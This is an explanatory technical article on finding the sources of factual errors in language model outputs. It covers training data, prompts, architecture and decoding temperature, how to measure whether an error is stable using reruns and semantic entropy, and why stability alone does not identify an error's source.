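# Finding the source of factual errors in language model outputs: training data, decoding, attention, and what rerunning can show

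## What it means for a false answer to have a source

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A factual error is a false statement about the world in a model's output, such as a wrong date or birthplace. Researchers mostly call these errors "hallucinations", a looser term that also covers text that contradicts a document the user supplied. The source of a factual error is whatever would have to be different for the error to go away. It might be the training text, the prompt, the computation inside the network or the rule that picks each token. The remedy depends on the source. A user can quickly delete a misleading passage from a prompt, but filling a gap in what the network learned takes new data and more training.

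### From training documents to a printed word

The training corpus is all the text on which a developer trains the model, from the web pages and books of pretraining to the smaller sets of examples used for later tuning. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it turns input into output, so as to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

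Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the training text, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ assigns. The sum is small when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, point out that every term rewards agreement with the corpus, whether or not the corpus is true. A page with a mistake therefore shapes the weights in the same way as an accurate page. Later tuning often adds an objective that rewards answers people are predicted to prefer, but this doesn't measure truth either.

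After training, the weights stay fixed but the context varies. The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token, including the instructions, the question, any retrieved passages, and its own answer so far. Most deployed models are transformers, which pass the context through many layers that contain two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the position where the answer will appear can draw on the earlier words "capital" and "Australia". Feed-forward layers process each position separately and, according to earlier research that Sadi and colleagues review, hold most stored factual associations. After the final layer, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

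A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the formula gives the model's own distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability; as $T$ grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. Decoding is the rule that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token then joins the context and the computation runs again.

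Changing the temperature widens or narrows the gaps between token probabilities but does not change their order, so a low setting helps only where the true answer is already the most probable. Suppose only two tokens matter, with a score of 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Sydney". "Sydney" then has a probability of about 0.27 at $T=1$, 0.12 at $T=0.5$ and 0.38 at $T=2$, and greedy decoding never picks it. If the scores are swapped, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.73 at $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=0.5$, and greedy decoding picks it every time. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) concludes that lower temperature can reduce variation between runs but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the weights. In a large test of questions about supplied documents, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that temperature zero gave the best accuracy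 in only 60% of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware.

### Five routes to "Sydney"

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". At least five different processes could have produced the same answer.

False statements in the training data are the obvious candidate for the source of a false answer. If enough pages name Sydney as Australia's capital, training raises the score of "Sydney" after questions about the capital, perhaps above that of "Canberra".

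But a false answer does not require a false document. Sydney is bigger and more famous than Canberra, and plenty of accurate text mentions it alongside Australia. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for this pattern in questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, roughly 40% to 70% named something more popular than the correct answer, and 20% to 40% named something that shared more Wikipedia pages with the subject of the question than the correct answer did. This is a correlation, and they used Wikipedia as a proxy for training data they could not see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, have stronger evidence because they controlled the data. They trained models from scratch on synthetic sequences that contained no falsehoods, in which a common association and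 a rare one shared most of their tokens. They varied the ratio between the two from 2:1 to 100:1 while holding other variables constant. The models tended to give the common answer where the rare one was correct, and the rate of this error rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio.

The error may instead come from the prompt, for example if a search tool pasted in a travel page that calls Sydney the capital. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested a simple version of this by telling models that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" would indicate a memorised answer and "London" one taken from the context. Sadi and colleagues planted false statements among unrelated true ones, using 111 facts, including one where Sydney replaced Canberra. In 31-line texts, every attention-based model tested with 410 million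 parameters or more repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time.

A fourth route to a false answer is missing knowledge. The network may have no usable association between Australia and its capital, so a well-known Australian city is a reasonable guess. For this question, that explanation is believable only for a very small model. Without any helpful text, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model correctly answered just 5 of Sadi and colleagues' 111 factual questions, while the 2.8-billion-parameter version answered 95. Much larger models also lack the knowledge to answer obscure questions. The same researchers collected a separate set of 111 wrong answers from three instruction-tuned models, one with about 120 billion parameters. When they asked each question again on its own, the models got two right.

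Finally, "Canberra" may have had the highest score and the sampler drew "Sydney" anyway. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) took questions that models answered correctly at temperature zero and asked each one ten times at every setting from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, by more than 60% in some small models. Because the models had answered every question correctly at temperature zero, raising the temperature could only lower accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four recent open models on an unselected set of 1,094 questions, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. Individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so this average is little help in determining whether sampling caused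 a particular "Sydney".

### A definition by difference

A factor is a source of an error if changing it, while everything else stays fixed, would remove the error or make it much less likely. The definition follows a long line of work in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's version for events that involve chance: one event depends causally on another if, had the other not occurred, its chance would have been much less than it actually was. The reference to chance matters here, because sampling is random. In symbols, with $f$ for the factor as it stands, $f'$ for the altered factor and $r$ for all the rest, the quantity of interest is

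$$\Delta = P(\text{Sydney} \mid do(f), r) - P(\text{Sydney} \mid do(f'), r)$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do$ to mark a value that someone sets rather than observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the difference with a barometer. Its reading predicts a storm because both depend on air pressure, but moving the dial by hand doesn't change the weather. An analyst who notices that "Sydney" appears mostly with long prompts has likewise found only a correlation. Deleting the suspect passage is an intervention, but a crude one, because it also shortens the prompt. A proper intervention must affect the outcome only through the factor under test. Swapping the false passage for a true one of equal length comes closer.

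On this definition, a source must be necessary in the circumstances but need not be enough by itself, and several factors can be necessary at once. For example, Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which mix information across the context through state-space layers. Both families were trained on the same corpus. At 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers chose facts that both models got right without any accompanying text, then planted falsehoods about those facts in 31-line texts. Pythia repeated the falsehood in 235 of 243 cases and Mamba in 63. Most of Pythia's errors therefore required both the planted line, since Pythia answered correctly without it, and Pythia's architecture, since Mamba usually did not repeat the same falsehood. The two families differ in more than attention, so the result can't be attributed to any one part of the design.

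By the same reasoning, an error can't be assigned to either "training data or decoding" alone, because every answer depends on both. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, suppose that sampling at $T=1$ drew "Sydney", which had a probability of 0.27. Greedy decoding would have reduced that probability to zero. Retraining without the pages that pair Sydney with Australia might have lowered its score from 1 to −2.6, and so its probability to about 0.01. Either change alone would have removed or nearly removed the error, so both factors are sources. The two reductions, 0.27 and 0.26, add up to 0.53, about twice the original probability, so a split such as "60% data, 40% decoding" has no clear meaning here.

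The opposite difficulty is what philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the training corpus contains many pages naming Sydney as Australia's capital, the prompt also contains such a page, and either source would be enough to produce the error. The model will still answer "Sydney" if an investigator removes the page from the prompt, or leaves it there and retrains the model on a clean corpus. Testing one factor at a time would therefore show no effect from either. An investigator who finds no effect from a single change has to try changes in combination before ruling a factor out.

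### Naming an error and explaining it

Much of the literature sorts errors into types. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic errors, which contradict the input, from extrinsic errors, which are inconsistent with the training data or reality. It also separates failures of factuality from failures of faithfulness to the input. "Sydney" is a failure of factuality on all five routes. When the prompt contains the travel page, the answer is also faithful to the input, but this doesn't show that the page caused the answer, because the model might have answered "Sydney" without it. Labels of this kind describe how an output relates to a reference. As Sadi and colleagues observe, they carry no information about the computation behind the output.

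Other schemes name causes directly. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) divides them among data, training and inference, and allows for overlap, as when biased data and unstable decoding compound each other. This is a sensible way to organise a field, but assigning a particular error to a stage still takes a test. *HART* (2026) automates the assignment, combining annotations of false spans of text with retrieved outside evidence to classify each span by type and error mechanism. Such a classifier can help researchers decide where to look first, but it only predicts the mechanism, without altering a factor to see whether the error goes away.

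A label for an error's source is more trustworthy if it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, as Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) show in *HACK*. They sorted errors by whether the model lacked the correct fact or could produce it under other prompts. They then steered the models by altering their internal activations during generation, reasoning that steering can only bring out a fact that is already stored. Steering broadly had the predicted effect, reducing errors by as much as 22% where the fact was present and by less than 8% where it was absent.

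### What each kind of access allows

The interventions an investigator can make depend on what they can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (prompts and outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (full activations and gradients), and treats information about training data separately. A slightly different division helps when tracing a factual error.

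| Access | What an investigator can do | What this can reveal about "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Rerun the prompt, reword it, add or remove passages | Whether the error recurs, and whether it depends on the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Read how likely each candidate token was | Whether "Sydney" led the field or was an unlucky draw |
| Weights | Read and alter activations, apply any decoding rule | Which internal computations the error depends on |
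| Corpus | Search the training text | Whether false pages exist, and how often Sydney appears beside Australia |
| Retraining | Train again with chosen documents removed or added | Whether the error would have arisen without those documents |

Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). With this access, an investigator can ask a question many times and measure how much the answers vary in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Black-box access may not be enough to test decoding, because Charnock and colleagues class control over the sampling method as grey-box access.

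Token probabilities can save many reruns. However, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common interfaces compute them from the raw scores, as if the temperature were 1, whatever temperature the sampler used. In the two-token example, an interface would report 0.27 for "Sydney" even if sampling at $T=2$ had raised its real chance to 0.38.

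An outsider may have one kind of access in the table without the others. If a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training corpus, an outsider can trace the error through the network but can only infer which documents contributed to it. An outsider who can search the corpus but not retrain the model may find a page that calls Sydney the capital, but can't establish whether that page affected the answer. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes as removing one training example, training again and comparing the results. This takes a new training run for every document, which influence functions avoid by estimating the effect from gradients. It also overlooks interactions between documents. If a thousand pages contain the same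 false claim, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though removing them all would change the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

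## How to rerun a prompt and measure whether an error is stable

Rerunning a prompt, which researchers call resampling, takes far less computation than retraining a model and requires only the model's outputs, so it is a sensible first test. An investigator sends the same prompt many times, in independent runs, and counts how often the false answer returns. The weights, context and decoding rule stay fixed while the sampler's random draws change. An error is stable if nearly every run gives the same false answer, even if the wording differs, and unstable if the answers vary widely.

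### Setting up the runs

The investigator first saves everything that went into the original answer, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's question), the earlier conversation, any retrieved passages, the exact model version, and the temperature and other sampling settings. Chat applications often hide some of these details, so an outsider may have to use the developer's programming interface and accept an imperfect match.

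Next, the investigator removes anything that could link the runs or make their prompts differ. Each run starts in a new conversation with memory turned off, since a memory feature can carry the first answer into the second run and make the model look more consistent than it is. Web search is also off, because live results change. If the original answer relied on search, the investigator pastes the passages it retrieved into every prompt, since a rerun without them would test a different prompt.

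The investigator then takes one greedy answer, at temperature 0, as a reference before drawing samples at a higher temperature. In their influential 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1 and took their reference answer at 0.1 instead of 0. The investigator counts every sample, including refusals and "I don't know", because dropping them would inflate the apparent agreement.

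### Grouping answers by meaning

"Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are different strings but the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, a relation called mutual entailment. The context is necessary because the word "Sydney" alone implies nothing about capitals.

The first answer forms the first group. The procedure compares each later answer with one member of every existing group and opens a new group if it finds no match. A second language model makes the comparisons. It receives the question and two answers, and labels the relation of the first answer to the second as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It then repeats the check with the two answers swapped.

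Because entailment has to hold both ways, the procedure puts a vague answer and a specific one in different groups, sometimes wrongly. In the *Nature* study, one model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure treated these as two meanings and reported uncertainty, although the reference answer was only the year. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated entailment judgements are also not perfectly transitive, so a model may match A with B and B with C but not A with C. With ten short answers, an investigator can read the groups and correct them by hand.

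### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If $n$ samples fall into $k$ groups with counts $c_1, \ldots, c_k$, the version that needs only outputs is

$$SE = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{c_i}{n} \ln \frac{c_i}{n}$$

Suppose that ten samples give "Sydney" seven times, "Canberra" twice and "Melbourne" once. Then

$$SE = 0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80$$

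The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten answers with different meanings give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

The entropy doesn't depend on which answer is true. Seven "Canberra", two "Sydney" and one "Melbourne" would also give 0.80. It also doesn't show how often the original error came back. If "Sydney" appears seven times in ten, the entropy is 0.61 when the other three answers are identical and 0.94 when all three differ. To judge whether a particular error is stable, an investigator should therefore record its repeat rate, here 70%, alongside the entropy.

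When token probabilities are available, a second version weights each distinct answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, so the simple count is a reasonable choice for a model behind a commercial interface.

### How well disagreement predicts errors

The 2024 *Nature* study tested semantic entropy, which three of its four researchers had introduced in 2023, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, covering trivia, biomedical questions, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. The main score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the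 model whether its own answer is true. The advantage over exact wordings supports grouping answers by meaning, since a model can phrase a settled answer in many ways.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar, incorrect one. They did not design the measure for errors that a model has learned consistently from its training data.

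Testing for errors in long answers takes an extra step, because a regenerated biography may cover different facts in a different order. For biographies of 21 people, the researchers split the text into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This version also beat their baselines on most measures, but it tests whether the model answers consistently about the fact, not whether the original prompt would produce the same sentence again.

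Counting how often each final answer appears can also work, and it doesn't need a separate model to compare meanings. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five samples at temperature 0.7 for each of 130 prompts on four OpenAI and Anthropic models. They extracted a final answer from each sample and computed the entropy of those answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.96 for instructions about format but only 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, which are closer to factual recall. The overall result therefore overstates how well the method detects factual errors.

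Disagreement between samples can't flag an error that the model keeps repeating, and such errors can be common. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) withheld definitions that questions depended on. One model made 229 errors under greedy decoding, and 93 of them recurred in all ten samples.

### What the number of samples buys

Entropy from a small sample tends to be too low because some possible answers have not appeared. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. With the usual ten samples, entropy calculated from simple counts was lower on average than a reference based on 100 samples and token probabilities.

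One remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ meanings appeared exactly once among $n$ samples, the Good-Turing estimate of the sample's coverage is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$. In the worked example only "Melbourne" appeared once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9. The Chao-Shen estimator uses this figure to adjust the entropy:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

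Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed share of meaning $i$. Multiplying it by $\hat{C}$ leaves some probability for unseen meanings, and the denominator is the chance that a meaning with the adjusted share would appear at least once in $n$ samples. For the counts 7, 2 and 1, the estimate rises from 0.80 to about 1.00 nats. McCabe and colleagues combined this adjustment with scores from an entailment model. On biomedical questions, their version reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. Faulty grouping can make the estimate too high by splitting one meaning into several.

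The Good-Turing adjustment does nothing for a unanimous sample. If all the answers agree, no meaning has appeared exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the entropy stays at 0. A confidence bound is more useful here. If the model repeats the error with true probability $q$, then $n$ independent samples all repeat it with probability $q^n$. Setting $q^n = 0.05$ gives the lowest repeat rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

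$$q_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 15 identical answers out of 15, this is about 0.82. The model might still give something else nearly one time in five.

| Samples, all identical | Lowest repeat rate at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 15 | 82% | 21% |
| 30 | 90% | 4% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% |

Mixed results are similarly uncertain. If an error recurs in seven of ten reruns, the standard two-sided 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

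Studies that average over many questions can use fewer samples for each. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a 2026 study of factual recall, drew eight responses per question. It tested this choice by repeatedly drawing subsets of the responses and recalculating the share of facts that a model got right more than half the time. With eight, that share was stable to within half a percentage point. This precision comes from the size of the question set. For a single question, eight identical answers only put the repeat rate above about 69%.

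Token probabilities can show how much a small sample of answers has missed. In an example from Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, a model wrongly named Charles Dickens, rather than Wilkie Collins, as the creator of the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff. The sampled answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but about 20% of the model's probability was on wordings that did not appear in the sample. Some of that 20% may belong to other ways of writing "Charles Dickens", so it does not directly measure the model's uncertainty. The researchers' measure treats the missing probability as ignorance about the answer and gave a score of 0.47 in this case. It did better than ordinary semantic entropy in most of their 40 comparisons, but it works only for short answers and requires token probabilities.

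The number of samples can vary by prompt, with harder prompts receiving more. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) keep a running estimate of the semantic entropy and its uncertainty, and draw more samples until the uncertainty is small enough. Their method matched the error detection of the *Nature* protocol with 59% as many samples on average. The gain again depends partly on token probabilities, which the method uses to set a minimum for the likelihood of each meaning already seen.

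### Stability depends on the temperature

The same network can look stable at one temperature and unstable at another. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The softmax formula then gives the leading answer, at temperature $T$, a probability of

$$q_T = \frac{0.9^{1/T}}{0.9^{1/T}+0.1^{1/T}}$$

If the leading answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, the chance that all 15 samples give it is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. At temperature 0.5, the leading answer's probability rises to 0.988 and the chance of 15 identical answers rises to about 83%. At 0.7, a common setting in experiments, that chance is about 53%. Unanimous answers at 0.5 are therefore consistent with mixed answers at 1.

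Experiments show the same dependence on temperature. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 false answers to which instruction-tuned models had given an average token probability of at least 0.95. They then drew ten samples for each prompt. For Mistral-7B, 94% of the errors persisted at temperature 0.2, 83% at 0.5, 68% at 0.7 and 44% at 1. The figures for Qwen3-8B were slightly higher at every temperature. Simhi and colleagues also found more false answers with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

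An error can become less stable at a high temperature without the correct answer appearing much more often. When Huang and colleagues raised Mistral-7B's temperature from 0.2 to 1, persistence fell by 50 percentage points, but the rate of correct answers rose only from 1% to 12%. Most of the variation came from other wrong answers.

Other sampling settings can hide alternatives altogether. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.9, which the *Nature* protocol used, a first token with a probability of 0.91 is the only one kept, so every answer starts with it. The cutoff may matter little in practice, since adding it at temperature 0.7 barely changed persistence in Huang and colleagues' test, but an investigator should still report it.

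The right temperature depends on what the investigator wants to know. Sampling at the original setting estimates how often users would see the error. Sampling at temperature 1 without cutoffs shows the distribution that the network itself produces. Temperature 0 can't measure uncertainty because it always selects the top-scoring token.

### Why temperature 0 may not repeat exactly

Greedy decoding on a shared server often returns different texts for the same prompt, although in principle it should always return the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

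The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 again gives 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240. A language model does a huge number of these additions for each token.

The order of addition can change with server traffic, not only at random. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the programs on its chips split long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores. These differences usually don't change the output of greedy decoding, but when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one scores higher. The rest of the text may then diverge.

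In the Feynman test, all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Grouping answers by mutual entailment would still separate them, because being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but not the reverse.

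Thinking Machines Lab confirmed the explanation by replacing the relevant programs with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely available program for serving models. Users of a commercial interface usually can't choose how the server adds numbers, but an investigator who runs an open model can keep the hardware, software and batch size fixed.

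A greedy answer from a shared server is therefore worth repeating a few times. If it changes, the model probably gave nearly equal probabilities to two or more tokens somewhere in the text. These repeats can't replace sampling, because how often each answer appears depends on the server's traffic, not on the probabilities the model assigned. If a false answer doesn't reappear at temperature 0, the recorded prompt may still be correct.

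### Rerunning and paraphrasing

Rewording the question is a different test from rerunning it, because it changes the context as well as the random draws. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on models that answer a question correctly but fail on a paraphrase with the same meaning. Rerunning the original question might never expose that weakness.

Mixing the two tests can also make stable behaviour look unstable. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 99% of the time to one wording and "Canberra" 99% of the time to another. If an investigator asks each wording five times and pools the ten answers, the answers will probably split evenly, with an entropy of about 0.69 nats, as if the model were guessing between two cities. Keeping the wordings separate shows that the model answers each one consistently. Five samples per wording would be enough to notice the contrast, though five identical answers would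 only support a repeat rate above about 55% for that answer.

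## Why a stable or unstable error does not identify its source

Rerunning a prompt can show whether an error is stable, but this does not identify the error's source. An error that returns every time may come from the training data, but it may also depend on the prompt or the decoding rule, which stay fixed across reruns just as the weights do. An error that comes and goes is not necessarily caused by decoding. The random draws determine which answer appears, but the true answer may never have had much chance of appearing.

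### Errors that survive every rerun

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines and counts stable errors, which it calls self-consistent. The researchers took a model's greedy answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens. They then used an entailment model to compare the 16 answers in pairs, and classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning and inconsistent otherwise. The number of self-consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten.

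The count covered five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, all instruction-tuned, on questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or increased. On TriviaQA, inconsistent errors fell from 23,560 in the smallest Llama model to 8,165 in the largest. Self-consistent errors rose from 1,124 to 3,819, with a peak of 4,831 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Their share of all errors grew from about 5% to 32%, and in the Qwen series from 7% to 29%. These models date from 2024, so the exact shares may not apply to current ones.

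The researchers then tested how well four kinds of detector could tell wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC scores (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) across four models and both datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
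| A classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition. The researchers selected errors on which every sample agreed, then computed entropy from samples at the same temperature, so it had to be close to zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the score can fall below chance. The drop in the hidden-state classifier's performance is more informative because the classifier doesn't use repeated samples. Self-consistent errors seem to resemble correct answers inside the network as well as in its output.

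Tan and colleagues present two case studies of possible causes. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model repeatedly answered aluminium instead of magnesium, and the researchers found blogs containing the same mistake. When asked which moon appears when the earth is between the moon and the sun, a model repeatedly answered a new moon instead of a full moon, and they suggest that it confused two closely related concepts. They write that the causes "still require deeper investigation", which might include controlled experiments, and that a conclusive answer would require the full training data.

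### Stable errors without false text

A controlled experiment shows that models can also make confident errors that don't come from false training text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with an adjustable probability, $\rho$; otherwise the researchers drew the attribute at random. Every training statement was true of the person it described.

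As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, detectors that used token probabilities, entropy, attention or hidden states became much worse at recognising false answers. The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and stronger correlations made the models give that reply less often. These tests measured confidence and did not rerun prompts, but a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will usually repeat it.

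Wang and colleagues used reruns to study real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each question ten times and measured how often the things named in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in the majority answer. The ten answers agreed more when these things appeared together more often. This part of the study is only correlational because the researchers had no control over the models' training data.

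A prompt can also cause a stable error about a fact the model knows. In the planted-falsehood experiment by Sadi and colleagues, all but the smallest of the attention-based models nearly always repeated the planted line, even on facts they had answered correctly without it. The experiment used only greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how often the models would repeat the line under sampling, but the line would still be in the prompt on every rerun.

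A prompt can mislead a model without stating anything false about the subject. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then placed a short introduction before them. One introduction was a child's request for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those errors passed a certainty threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones. A later study by Simhi's group, *HACK*, found a similar range of 9% to 43%.

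The two introductions produced these confident errors on the same questions more often than they would have if the errors were noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, with token probability as the measure of certainty, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both. Random subsets of the errors overlapped by less than 4%. Some questions therefore seem especially vulnerable, which suggests that the introduction and something in the weights jointly produced the error.

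Later tuning may make such errors more stable. In the experiment with the child's request, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. This comparison covers the whole tuning process, so it can't show which examples or training objective raised these probabilities.

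Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, similarly suggests that tuning on human preferences could concentrate GPT-4.1's probability on one answer without making it more accurate, but does not identify the cause of the model's consistent errors. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question using their own prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from their position, another property of the prompt that rerunning leaves unchanged.

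The most direct evidence against reading stability as a sign of bad data comes from a study that kept the data and weights the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning. Each model answered every question eight times in both modes, with the same sampling settings. For a question with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the study computed

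$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$ is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random without replacement, give the same answer. If four of six wrong samples give one answer and the other two give another, $C$ is $(12+2)/30$, or about 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised the average of $C$ in all ten model-dataset comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the two averages covered different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes made at least two errors, and $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. These were mathematics and multiple-choice problems, so the size of the effect may differ for recalled facts. But the training data can't explain why the same network repeated its mistakes more with reasoning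 on.

### Unstable errors without bad luck

An unstable error also does not identify its source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The random draws explain why the three dates differed, but they do little to explain why all three were wrong. If the network has no usable record of a birthday, it may spread probability over much of the calendar. With an even spread over 365 dates, three samples would all be wrong about 99% of the time. Greedy decoding would return the highest-scoring date on every run, so the error would be stable, but the answer would be no less likely to be false. The underlying problem is missing knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues argue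 that such errors arise even when the training data contains no mistakes.

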